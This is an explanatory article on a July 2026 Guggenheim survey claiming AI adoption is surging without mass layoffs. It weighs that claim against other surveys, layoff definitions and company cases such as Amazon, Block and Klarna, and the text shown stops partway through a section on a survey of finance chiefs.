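# The July 2026 Guggenheim survey on AI use and layoffs in large companies

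## What the survey is and what its headline claims

The Guggenheim survey is a poll of 150 IT professionals at large companies by the investment bank Guggenheim Securities. ZeroHedge, a financial news and commentary site, reported it in July 2026 under a headline saying that AI adoption was surging and that mass layoffs had not come. Many people had expected such layoffs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

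The headline combines two claims that need different evidence. It makes sense to ask the people who run companies' computer systems whether those companies use more AI. Whether anyone has lost a job is a payroll question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a layoff.

### Guggenheim Securities and sell-side research

Guggenheim Securities advises companies on mergers, helps them raise capital, trades securities for clients and publishes research on shares. It belongs to Guggenheim Partners, a financial group that also manages money for investors. Guggenheim Securities says it has more than 1,100 professionals and that its analysts cover 375 companies. One of its research teams follows IT services and software, whose customers include the sort of people who answered this survey.

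*Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, published by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), distinguishes sell-side from buy-side analysts. Sell-side analysts typically work for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and on their own account, and they recommend shares to those customers. Buy-side analysts advise only the fund that employs them. The small print under Guggenheim Securities' *Schwartz on Capital Markets* states that the firm is a registered broker-dealer, so its research is sell-side.

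Such research is meant to help investors decide what to buy and sell. The Daily Upside's *Guggenheim Calls Time on SaaSpocalypse Fears* (2026), for instance, reported that Guggenheim's John DiFucci called beaten-down software shares an opportunity for patient investors. Analysts like him want to know what large companies will spend on AI and on ordinary software. They also care about layoffs, because many software firms charge by the user and a customer with fewer employees needs fewer licences. They don't need a careful estimate of how many jobs AI has removed, so a survey written for investors may not include one.

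Brokers usually give their research away. They earn commissions when clients trade on it, and favourable coverage can help them win banking business from the companies they cover. The SEC says readers should know about these conflicts of interest, but that a conflict does not make a recommendation wrong. Rules dating from 2002 bar investment bankers from supervising analysts and require research reports to disclose the firm's banking ties to the companies covered.

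Those disclosures are in the report itself, which most people never get to read. Guggenheim Securities directs anyone who wants its research to a sales representative or a portal with a login. The public usually hears of such a note when a journalist or website obtains a copy and writes about it. These articles keep the striking percentages but seldom reprint the questionnaire or the breakdown of who answered, and readers need both to judge a claim about layoffs.

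### What "adoption is surging" would need

AI adoption is the share of firms, or of workers, that use AI. Estimates vary widely depending on who is counted and how the question is asked, so different figures can all be right. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use of AI in at least one business function, but only 44% said that AI was scaling across their enterprise. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Hartley and colleagues counted American workers instead of firms and found that the share using AI was in the mid-to-high 30% range at the end of 2025.

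The adoption rate also depends on how company size is counted. Suppose nine firms with 10 workers each use no AI, and a tenth firm with 910 workers uses it. Adoption is 10% if every firm counts equally, and 91% if each firm counts in proportion to its workers, which statisticians call an employment-weighted rate. That 91% is the share of workers whose firm uses AI, not necessarily the share who use it themselves. A survey of only large companies, like Guggenheim's, would leave out the nine small firms.

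A surge is a change over time, so supporting the claim requires at least two measurements, with the same question put to similar companies on both dates. McKinsey's 44%, for example, can be compared with its figure of 38% a year earlier. A single poll can only rely on what respondents remember or plan.

Companies that answer "yes" can also differ in how much they use AI and what kind they use. More than two thirds of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week. A chatbot answers messages, while an AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. An agent told to fix a fault in a program might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, and try again when they fail. A company where staff ask a chatbot to polish their emails and a company that has handed routine programming to agents both count as adopters, but the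 second has much more reason to rethink how many programmers it employs.

One way to measure the volume of AI use is to count tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and vendors usually bill by the token. An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question because it reads and writes at every step, so a company's token count can rise sharply while its adoption rate stays the same. But people can inflate the count by "tokenmaxxing", slang for using as many tokens as possible regardless of what the result is worth, often because their employer rewards or tracks use.

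### Layoffs and the other ways a company shrinks

Headcount is the number of people a firm employs. A layoff is a dismissal for business reasons rather than for the worker's conduct. Layoffs reduce headcount, but so does attrition, where people quit or retire and the firm does not replace them.

A hypothetical company starts the year with 10,000 employees. In a normal year, 600 quit, 200 retire, and the company hires 800 people to replace them. Here is that year beside two others in which the company shrinks.

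| | Normal year | Attrition | Layoffs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Employees in January | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Quits | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Retirements | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Layoffs | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| New hires | 800 | 300 | 800 |
| Employees in December | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

In the attrition column, headcount falls by 5% and nobody is dismissed. An IT manager there could truthfully say that AI had led to no layoffs, even if the company left 500 of its 800 vacancies unfilled entirely because of AI. The 500 applicants who would otherwise have got those jobs lose out, but no count of layoffs includes them because they were never on the payroll.

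Slower hiring doesn't have to reduce headcount. If the company had planned to grow by hiring 1,200 people but hired only 800, it would end the year with 10,000 employees, 400 fewer than planned, and only someone who knew the plan could see the shortfall.

Headcount also leaves out contractors. Suppose the company also uses 1,000 programmers from an outside agency and sends 300 of them away. Its headcount stays the same, because those programmers were on the agency's payroll. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* also defines employment as the people on an establishment's own payroll, in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. If the agency then laid off the 300, the layoffs would be the agency's, so a survey of its client would miss them.

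The BLS's monthly *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* separates most of these movements. It divides departures into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations, which include retirements. The attrition column above would appear there as 600 quits, 200 other separations and unusually few hires. The division is imperfect for the present purpose because "layoffs and discharges" combines people whose jobs disappeared with people fired for misconduct.

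The distinction matters in practice because falling headcount is common. Of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large firms worldwide, 994 (83%) had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year before, according to S&P Global (2026). S&P judged that AI alone could not explain such widespread falls. On AI specifically, the share of large enterprises in its survey that reported job reductions was 8 percentage points higher than the share that reported gains, which economists call a net balance of minus 8. This figure does not measure how many jobs were lost, because a firm that lost ten jobs counts as much as one that lost a thousand.

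### What "mass layoff" means in American law

In everyday speech a mass layoff is any dismissal of a lot of people at once. The law is more exact. The U.S. Congress' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, or WARN Act, obliges employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. It defines one as a cut that, within 30 days and at a single site, costs either

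- at least 50 people their jobs, if they make up at least 33% of the employees there, or
- at least 500 people, whatever their share.

Part-time workers and people who quit, retire or lose their jobs for cause do not count towards these numbers. Under the Labor Department's rules, in eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), contract staff on another employer's payroll are not "affected employees" of the business where they work.

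An employer cannot avoid the legal definition of a mass layoff simply by cutting in small batches. Three rounds of 40 dismissals at a site of 300 people each fall short of 50, but if they come within 90 days they count together as 120, or 40% of the site, unless the employer can show that the rounds had separate causes. Dismissals at different sites do not count together. If the invented company dismissed its 500 people at one headquarters in one month, that would legally be a mass layoff, but dismissing 25 people at each of 20 offices would not.

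The legal definition of a mass layoff excludes job losses from a "plant closing", which under the eCFR rules includes shutting down a distinct work function within a site if 50 or more people lose their jobs. A company that closed a 60-person customer support desk and gave the work to AI agents would probably have carried out a plant closing. It would still owe the staff 60 days' notice, but if asked only about mass layoffs in the legal sense, it would answer "none".

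The published account of the Guggenheim survey does not show which meaning of "mass layoff" the survey used. The claim that none had come would be fairly informative under the everyday meaning, but under the legal meaning there could still have been many dismissals. Either meaning would be compatible with the attrition column in the table. To support the claim, a survey would have to ask someone in a position to know how many people each company dismissed over a stated period. It would also need the company's usual layoff rate for comparison, because large companies dismiss some people in most years for reasons unrelated to AI. If the claim is about AI's effect, the survey would also have to establish the reasons for the dismissals, which is the hardest part.

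### Four kinds of evidence on AI and jobs

The Guggenheim survey most closely resembles a survey of executives, though the IT professionals who answered it are not always executives. Executives can describe plans and motives that no statistic records, but outsiders cannot check their answers, and the executives may not know the answers themselves. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firms over the past three years. The same executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. At least one of those groups is wrong, and the gap gives some idea of how much survey results depend on who answers.

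Official business surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's, sample firms of all sizes and can repeat a question in the same words. This makes them the better guide to how common AI is and how fast it is spreading, but their short questionnaires provide little information about how intensively a firm uses AI or how many jobs it has changed.

Counts of announced cuts add up the job cuts that employers make public and sort them by the reason given. They are quick and capture what employers say about AI, but they miss attrition and unannounced cuts, and the stated reasons are not verified. In these counts, an AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer, or whoever does the counting, names AI as a reason. Employers may have motives for naming it. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article about a report from the Yale Budget Lab,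 a research centre, raises the question of "AI-washing", in which a company presents cuts it would have made anyway as the result of AI. In Gallup data reported by Fox Business in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026), only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the primary reason. That figure is not decisive either, because restructuring was among the common explanations, and a worker whose department has just been restructured may have no way of knowing whether AI was behind it.

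Payroll and employment data record what happened to jobs, regardless of the stated cause. According to the BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, the turnover survey covers all private nonfarm establishments and government, so it can detect a hiring slowdown that no company announced. It does not record why a job ended or a vacancy stayed empty, and in economy-wide totals, growth in some occupations can hide a sharp fall in another.

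## Why mass layoffs were expected, 2025 to spring 2026

People expected mass layoffs more because of forecasts than because of any of this evidence. The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. On 28 May 2025, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment from a little over 4% to 10–20% within one to five years. He imagined a world in which AI had cured cancer, the economy grew by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

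In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could code like a mid-level engineer, and that companies would eventually need fewer people for this work. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more hopeful and pointed to the prosperity that earlier technologies had brought. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made a less dramatic forecast than Amodei's, but about his own employees. In June, Fortune (2025) reported an email in which he told staff that AI would probably "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years.

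Axios also suggested that employers might first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and only then replace existing workers with AI agents. The first two steps do not involve layoffs, so even if Amodei was right, a survey of layoffs might show no effect for some time. Axios reported that it had talked to scores of chief executives and that every one of them was working out how AI could displace workers at scale. Those conversations were private, so outsiders cannot check this claim. Axios also disclosed that it required its own managers to explain why AI could not do a job before they could hire for it.

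Critics accused Amodei of hyping his product, and he had spent the day of the interview on stage promoting it. He answered that they should ask what would happen if he was right. His commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false.

### What bankers and executives expected in autumn 2025

In October 2025, Goldman Sachs asked more than 100 of its investment bankers how their clients were using AI. According to *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), 11% of the clients were cutting jobs because of AI, as were 31% of those in technology, media and communications. Of the bankers, 47% said their clients used AI mostly to raise productivity and revenue, and about a fifth said mostly to cut costs.

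The bankers expected much more to come, predicting that AI would help reduce clients' headcount by 4% within a year and 11% within three years. The deepest three-year cut they predicted was 14%, at financial institutions. Their answers are second-hand, but bankers who advise on mergers and fundraising hear about clients' plans earlier than most people.

Fortune presented the results as a sign that the real "meltdown" was still ahead. But headcount could fall by the bankers' figure of 11% over three years without layoffs. At the hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, that is 1,100 jobs. About 800 people quit or retire there every year, or 2,400 over three years, so leaving fewer than half of those vacancies unfilled would be enough.

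Mercer, a consulting firm in the Marsh group, ran an online survey in September and October 2025 for Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), with about 12,000 respondents in 16 geographies and 16 industries. Tom's Hardware reported in *Survey reveals that 99% of CEOs now expect AI-driven layoffs* that 99% of executives expected AI "to lead to at least some headcount reduction in the next two years". The quoted wording is Mercer's, from the report's summary, which doesn't include the survey question.

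The 12,000 include employees, investors and personnel managers, but the finding rests on a much smaller group of senior executives, 825 of them according to The Next Web's *75% of C-suite leaders say agentic AI lives up to the hype*. Cutting ten jobs out of 50,000 would count as "at least some", so the near-unanimity shows that executives expected AI to affect staffing, but not how large an effect they expected. The headline in Tom's Hardware went further than Mercer had, changing executives to CEOs and headcount reduction to layoffs.

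In other answers to the same survey, executives didn't appear to be planning mass layoffs. In Mercer's *Investors Say Companies Combining Human and AI Capabilities Gain a Competitive Advantage*, 65% of executives expected to redeploy or retrain between 11% and 30% of their workforce because of AI within two years. More than half named a shortage of talent as the main influence on their staffing plans.

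Executives also sound less unanimous when a survey offers them a choice of outcomes. According to The Next Web, the organisers of the AI Infra Summit conference polled leaders of very large companies in April 2026. Over the next three years, 14% expected their teams to grow, 38% expected the same number of people to produce more, and 48% expected reductions. Only 10% said they would replace a significant number of roles with AI agents. The poll had just 29 respondents, each worth about three percentage points, so it can't overturn Mercer's finding. But it shows that leaders can expect some reduction without expecting mass replacement.

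### Amazon, Block and Klarna

Large job cuts seemed to confirm the forecasts. The most prominent was at Amazon. On 28 October 2025, Beth Galetti, the company's head of personnel, told employees that it would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles, which Fortune (2025) put at about 4% of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees.

In the memo, which Amazon published, Galetti said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy, remove layers of management and move resources to the company's biggest bets. She brought up AI later, when she anticipated the question of why a successful company would cut jobs. She wrote that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and allowed companies to innovate much faster, and that Amazon needed a leaner organisation to keep up. She presented AI as a reason to move quickly and did not write that it had taken over the work of 14,000 people.

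Jassy was more explicit two days later, telling investors on a call that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He blamed culture and the layers that build up when a company grows quickly. Amazon's total workforce had grown from about 650,000 at the start of 2019 to around 1.6 million.

Some of the press attributed the cuts to AI. Computer Weekly reported that Galetti had specified that Amazon's investments in AI prompted and enabled them, which is not in her memo. Quiroz-Gutierrez listed Amazon among the AI-related layoffs and described the 14,000 as middle managers, although Galetti had mentioned only corporate roles. The link to AI was only an inference, though a plausible one, since Jassy had predicted in June that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce, and "not right now" is consistent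 with that prediction. In January 2026, when Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 further cuts, Galetti again wrote of layers, ownership and bureaucracy and did not mention AI.

Such announcements can also seem large even when they are small compared with ordinary layoffs. Axios noted that American employers laid off about 1.7 million people in August 2025, which was still below the pre-pandemic trend. Amazon's 14,000 job cuts would be less than 1% of that month's total, even if every affected employee had worked in the United States and none had found another role at the company. Amazon gave most of them 90 days to look for one.

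Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, did name AI when he announced that he was laying off half of the staff. He attributed the layoffs to AI "paired with smaller and flatter teams", and many people assumed that other financial companies would follow, according to American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026). This was much closer to what Amodei had warned of than anything at Amazon. But Amazon had also given flatter teams as its explanation, and Dorsey's statement alone is not enough to tell how many of the jobs would have been cut without AI.

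Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, shrank its workforce as it adopted AI, with little need for layoffs. In early 2024 it introduced a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, which it said did the work of 700 human agents. That December Klarna said it had hired nobody for a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, resulting in "lower quality", and that it was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

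Klarna hired very few people, though many took its return to hiring as proof that replacing workers with AI had failed. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that the company had two new customer service agents, both freelance, and was testing a scheme in which such workers would choose their own hours. A spokesperson told her that Klarna still did not replace employees who left. Because the new agents were freelancers, hiring them may not have raised Klarna's headcount.

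Klarna's workforce kept shrinking, from about 5,500 in the third quarter of 2022 to below 3,000 three years later, according to Computer Weekly, as AI took on the work of people who left. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Siemiatkowski put the company's natural attrition at about 20% a year. At that rate, a company of 5,500 that replaced nobody would have 4,400 people after one year, 3,520 after two and about 2,800 after three, so attrition alone could account for nearly the whole fall.

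Zepeda (2026), in *‘AI Won’t Take Your Job’ and Other Things CEOs Say*, wrote that Klarna had cut 700 customer service roles and then started hiring again. But 700 was Klarna's estimate of how many agents' work the chatbot did, not the number of people it dismissed.

### Why a company might name AI, or avoid naming it

Bradley Leimer, a banking consultant, told American Banker that some companies had blamed layoffs on AI to cover for overhiring, weak profits or other management problems. This is the "AI-washing" that the Yale Budget Lab raised in its report. For example, a company that hired too many people during the pandemic could credit AI and make its layoffs look like modernisation, rather than admit its mistake.

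Investors add to the temptation. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios that companies were under a lot of pressure to show investors and boards that they were adopting AI. In Mercer's survey, 72% of investors agreed that companies combining human and AI capabilities were in a position to gain a competitive advantage. A company that has spent heavily on AI needs to show results, and a smaller payroll is easier to show than better decisions or faster work. Klarna may have had this motive, since it advertised in 2024 how few people it needed and listed its shares in New York in September 2025.

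Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet. Workers who hear that AI replaced their colleagues will wonder whether they are next, and the company needs them to adopt the technology. The share of employees worried about losing their job to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in the latest Mercer survey. Customers may object too, and Siemiatkowski evidently thought it important to promise them a human. Axios reported that few chief executives wanted to admit publicly that they were holding back hiring until they knew what AI could do. A company that shrinks by attrition doesn't have to decide what to say, because it can leave vacancies unfilled without announcing it.

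These motives have opposite effects, and there is no reason to think they cancel out. Dorsey's statement may overstate the role of AI at Block, and Jassy's may understate it at Amazon. Any total of AI-attributed layoffs relies on statements like these, so it could be too high or too low.

### Few cuts so far, many expected

By spring 2026 the forecasts were about a year old, and banking offered a fairly direct test of them. Banks employ many clerical and administrative workers, and the Goldman bankers had predicted the deepest cuts at financial institutions. In an American Banker survey of 206 bank executives, only 3% said AI had led to workforce reductions at their firms, while 28% reported efficiency gains and 12% said AI had augmented people's roles.

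Of the same executives, 33% at large national banks and 30% at midsize and regional banks expected significant headcount reductions within 12 months. The 3% figure for reductions so far apparently includes cuts of any size, which would make the gap wider than it looks. However, the percentages for AI's effects so far are all low, possibly because the survey asked each executive only for the main effect. In that case, some banks that had cut a few jobs would be counted under efficiency gains, but this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

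Executives may know about plans they have not yet carried out. HSBC's chief executive, for example, had spoken in March of a multi-year restructuring that could eliminate 20,000 jobs, about a tenth of the bank's workforce. But since at least the autumn of 2025, executives had been expecting cuts in the near future, and their forecasts deserve less weight each time they repeat them with the cuts still a year away.

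One survey seemed to show that the cuts had already happened. In the third quarter of 2025, the research firm Gartner questioned 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. All the companies were testing or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions (Gartner, 2026), far above Goldman's 11% from about the same time.

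The two results conflict less than they appear to. Goldman asked about clients of every kind and counted only cuts made because of AI. Gartner chose companies that were already automating, and 80% of them reported reductions, though not necessarily because of the technology. Reductions were common among large companies anyway, with S&P Global putting the share at 83%. The groups and periods differ, but the comparison gives little sign that the companies Gartner chose were unusually likely to shrink.

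Gartner's main finding was that companies with high returns on their autonomous technology were about as likely to have reduced their workforce as companies with modest or negative returns. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, said that many chief executives used layoffs "to demonstrate quick AI returns", but that the cuts made room in the budget without creating a return.

This is useful evidence against the idea that successful automation leads to layoffs, but weaker evidence that cutting staff doesn't improve returns. Zepeda took the survey to mean that companies that cut the most did no better than those that cut the least, but Gartner's announcement compares how common cuts were, not how large. The executives also judged their own returns, and did so in 2025, perhaps too early for savings from recent cuts to appear. If the finding holds, it removes one reason to expect a wave of layoffs,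 because companies that copy their more successful rivals would not see staff cuts as the cause of that success.

Amodei himself sounded less like his earlier warnings at an event in New York on 5 May 2026, the day Gartner published this. He suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper legal work, for instance, might bring in so many new clients that law firms would need more lawyers.

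The argument depends on how much demand grows. If each lawyer can do ten times as much, clients have to buy ten times as much legal work to keep the same number of lawyers employed. If they buy only five times as much, half the jobs disappear. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that this could cause a "big disruption", because new demand takes time to develop. He said companies could either do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with what they had. Lichtenberg wondered whether Amodei had changed his mind because of new evidence or because gloomy forecasts had begun to hurt Anthropic politically.

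Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. That counts against the early end of Amodei's original forecast, but the late end, five years from the interview, is not until May 2030.

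## AI use and job effects as measured before July 2026

Three surveys much larger than Guggenheim's covered AI and jobs in the winter of 2025–26. The US Census Bureau ran one, and researchers working with central banks surveyed senior executives for the other two. All three found that AI had so far had little or no effect on employment at most firms. Their estimates of how many firms use AI differed far more.

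### The Census Bureau's survey

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers employers of every size in most industries outside farming and government. Each year the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks for a year. The questionnaire is voluntary and has 24 questions, mostly about things like sales, staffing and demand.

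In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses replied to each round of the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, roughly one in ten of those contacted, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that statisticians compensate by giving extra weight to the kinds of business that reply less often, sorted by state, industry and size. They use only three size classes, and the top one starts at 20 employees, so it includes both a company of 25 people and one of 25,000. The weighting also doesn't correct the results if AI users are more likely to reply than similar firms that don't use AI.

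The AI question covers only the previous two weeks. From autumn 2023, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker whose staff wrote advertisements with a chatbot could reasonably answer no, because they did not use it to make furniture. On 17 November 2025, the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, so the same furniture maker should now answer yes.

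Measured adoption nearly doubled after the wording changed. Allen reports that the old series rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. The new series was at about 18% at the end of December. At the old pace, adoption would have risen by about one point in those three months instead of eight, so most of the jump must come from the new wording.

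The industry figures also suggest that the survey's new wording caused most of the jump. Reported AI use rose 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services such as law and consulting, where drafting a document with AI already counted as producing the service. The effect of the wording can't be separated exactly from real growth, because a government shutdown left the survey without data from 6 October to 16 November, the six weeks just before the change. A chart that joins the two series will show a surge in late 2025 that is mostly due to the new wording.

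AI use has grown modestly under the new wording. Between mid-December 2025 and 3 May 2026, 17–20% of firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The figure in the last survey round was 19.8%, close to the roughly 21% of firms that had said in December they would be using AI within six months. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

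About 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Use varied about as much by industry, from 39.7% in information businesses and 33.9% in finance and insurance to around 14% in retail. Guggenheim's respondents all worked at large companies, so 37% is a better benchmark for them than 20%, although many firms with 250 employees would be too small to interest an investment bank.

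### Higher figures from executives and workers

Yotzov and colleagues got their average of 69% by adding AI questions to four existing business surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank run three of them, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them, which is an advantage because paid online surveys of executives attract impostors. By one estimate, impostors can make up to 80% of respondents.

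AI adoption was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Executives chose from a list of technologies that included robotics and driverless vehicles, though few firms used either. The most common technology was text generation with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which 41% of firms used. About 30% processed data with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in the data.

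The British panel had answered the same question between February and April 2025, when 61% of its firms used AI, ten points fewer than in the following winter. This rise is better evidence of fast growth than the Census jump because the wording stayed the same.

Workers' answers show a similar rise. The Real-Time Population Survey, a poll of American adults, includes the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In November 2025 about 41% of workers said yes, nearly ten points more than a year earlier. By May 2026 the share was 45%, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

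### How adoption can be 18% and 78% at once

The published rates can all be right, as a hypothetical economy of 100 firms and 1,800 workers shows. Four large firms have 210 workers each, and the other 96 firms have 10 each.

The statistics office asks 100 firms a demanding question about AI, and 18 answer yes, two large and 16 small. Those 18 firms employ 580 people, 420 at the large firms and 160 at the small ones, so the employment-weighted rate is 32%.

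The central bank asks executives an easier question, with a list of technologies to choose from. All four large firms and 56 of the small ones would answer yes. The bank wants to hear from the big employers, so it surveys all four large firms but only 12 small ones, seven of which use AI. Eleven of the 16 respondents, or 69%, say yes. Weighting the results to represent the whole workforce raises the rate to 78%, because the 60 firms that would say yes employ 1,400 of the 1,800 workers.

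Many of those 1,400 people never touch AI themselves. A pollster who asks the workers finds 740 users, or 41% of the workforce.

| Question | What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Demanding | All firms equally | 18 of 100 firms | 18% |
| Demanding | Workers at firms that say yes | 580 of 1,800 workers | 32% |
| Own use at work | Workers who use AI | 740 of 1,800 workers | 41% |
| Easier | Surveyed firms equally | 11 of 16 firms | 69% |
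| Easier | Workers at firms that say yes | 1,400 of 1,800 workers | 78% |

In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. The Census sample has roughly the same mix of firm sizes as the country. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 27% of responses come from firms with at least 250 employees.

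Allen explains that the American 78% is weighted by employment, and that the same survey gives 69.4% when every responding firm counts equally. The 69% in *Firm Data on AI* matches this only by coincidence, since it is an average across four countries. Three different measures come to 41%: the share of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs, the share of firms in the four countries that generate text with language models, and the employment-weighted share of firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, from the Census Bureau's extra questions on AI.

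Allen thinks the biggest reason for the disagreement is probably who or what each survey samples and counts. That explains the gap between firms and workers well, but results the Census Bureau published later in April 2026 suggest that it explains the gap between the bureau and the Atlanta Fed less well. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, but the executives' rate, weighted the same way, is 78%. Weighting therefore explains 14 points of the 60-point gap, and the other 46 must come mostly from the questions and from who answers them.

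Allen offers several possible explanations. The Census question used to be about production, and respondents may still take it to mean substantial use. About one in ten respondents did not know whether their business used AI. Senior executives may feel pressure to say that their business uses it. The list of technologies could also matter, because someone who would not call a warehouse sorting system "AI" might still tick "image processing using machine learning". Nobody has tested these explanations against each other by asking the same firms both questions.

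A survey like Guggenheim's could therefore also have found a high adoption rate among large companies in 2025 if it had counted even limited AI use as adoption.

### What firms reported about jobs

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau added a supplement with a longer set of AI questions to its regular survey. About 117,000 businesses responded, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The 18% and 32% used in the invented economy are real results from this supplement. Only 2% of firms had AI-related decreases in employment.

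The 2% is a share of firms, not jobs, but it is consistent with how firms said they used AI. Of the firms using AI, 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms where AI replaced tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number. Most firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

AI can replace tasks without removing jobs. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, used an earlier Census supplement and found that about 27% of AI-using firms had replaced worker tasks, but only about 5% had seen employment change, up or down. Based on the firms' expectations, that 5% would rise to nearly 12% in the near future. The later 2% figure covers only decreases, so it can't be used to check whether those expectations were right.

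One finding gives reason to doubt that the effect on jobs will stay small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report employment decreases if they used AI in more functions or invested more in changing their operations around it. After accounting for those two factors, it found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their own tasks and job losses. This is only a correlation, and a firm that was already restructuring might expand its use of AI and cut jobs at the same time. But it suggests that a company can give everyone a chatbot without cutting staff, and that job cuts are more likely at companies that rebuild their operations around AI, of which there were few in early 2026.

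Yotzov and colleagues found that AI's average effect on employment over the previous three years was almost zero. American executives put it at −0.09% and British ones at −0.14%, while German and Australian executives reported small gains. On productivity, 89% of executives reported no effect, and the average gain was 0.29%. Yotzov and colleagues did not ask the executives whether people had been laid off. The New York Fed did ask about layoffs in its regional business surveys, and the Federal Reserve (2026) noted in March that very few firms reported any caused by AI in the past year. The surveyed firms expected more layoffs and less hiring in future.

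The expected cut of 0.7% over three years is also an average across countries with different expectations. Executives in Britain expected a cut of 1.4% and those in the United States 1.2%, and larger British firms expected deeper cuts than smaller ones. Across all countries, 63% of firms expected no effect. Expected cuts have grown, at least in Britain, where the figure from the same question was 0.8% in early 2025.

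Some of the British executives who expected cuts also said how they would make them. They expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures. For the hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, a 1.4% cut means 140 fewer jobs over three years, with about 93 from reduced hiring and 47 from extra departures, not all of them necessarily layoffs. The split is rough because only a small part of the British panel got this question.

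It is hard to say how far to trust the predictions. The same panels have forecast their firms' sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately, but predicting what a new technology will do over three years is harder, and experience with ordinary hiring plans may not help much. The executives also made predictions only for their own firms, so their answers leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet and jobs that appear elsewhere because AI makes things cheaper.

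### The survey of finance chiefs

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 734 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. The main group, who answered in November and December 2025, came from the CFO Survey, a panel run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The rest were members of two business networks and Duke alumni. The median company had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million, and only about a fifth of the companies had 500 employees or more.

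The researchers asked executives how much AI had changed various things at their company in 2025, including total employment, and how much it would change them in 2026. Asking executives, rather than inferring AI's effect from payrolls, separates that effect from those of interest rates, tariffs and everything else that affects hiring, provided that executives can tell these effects apart.

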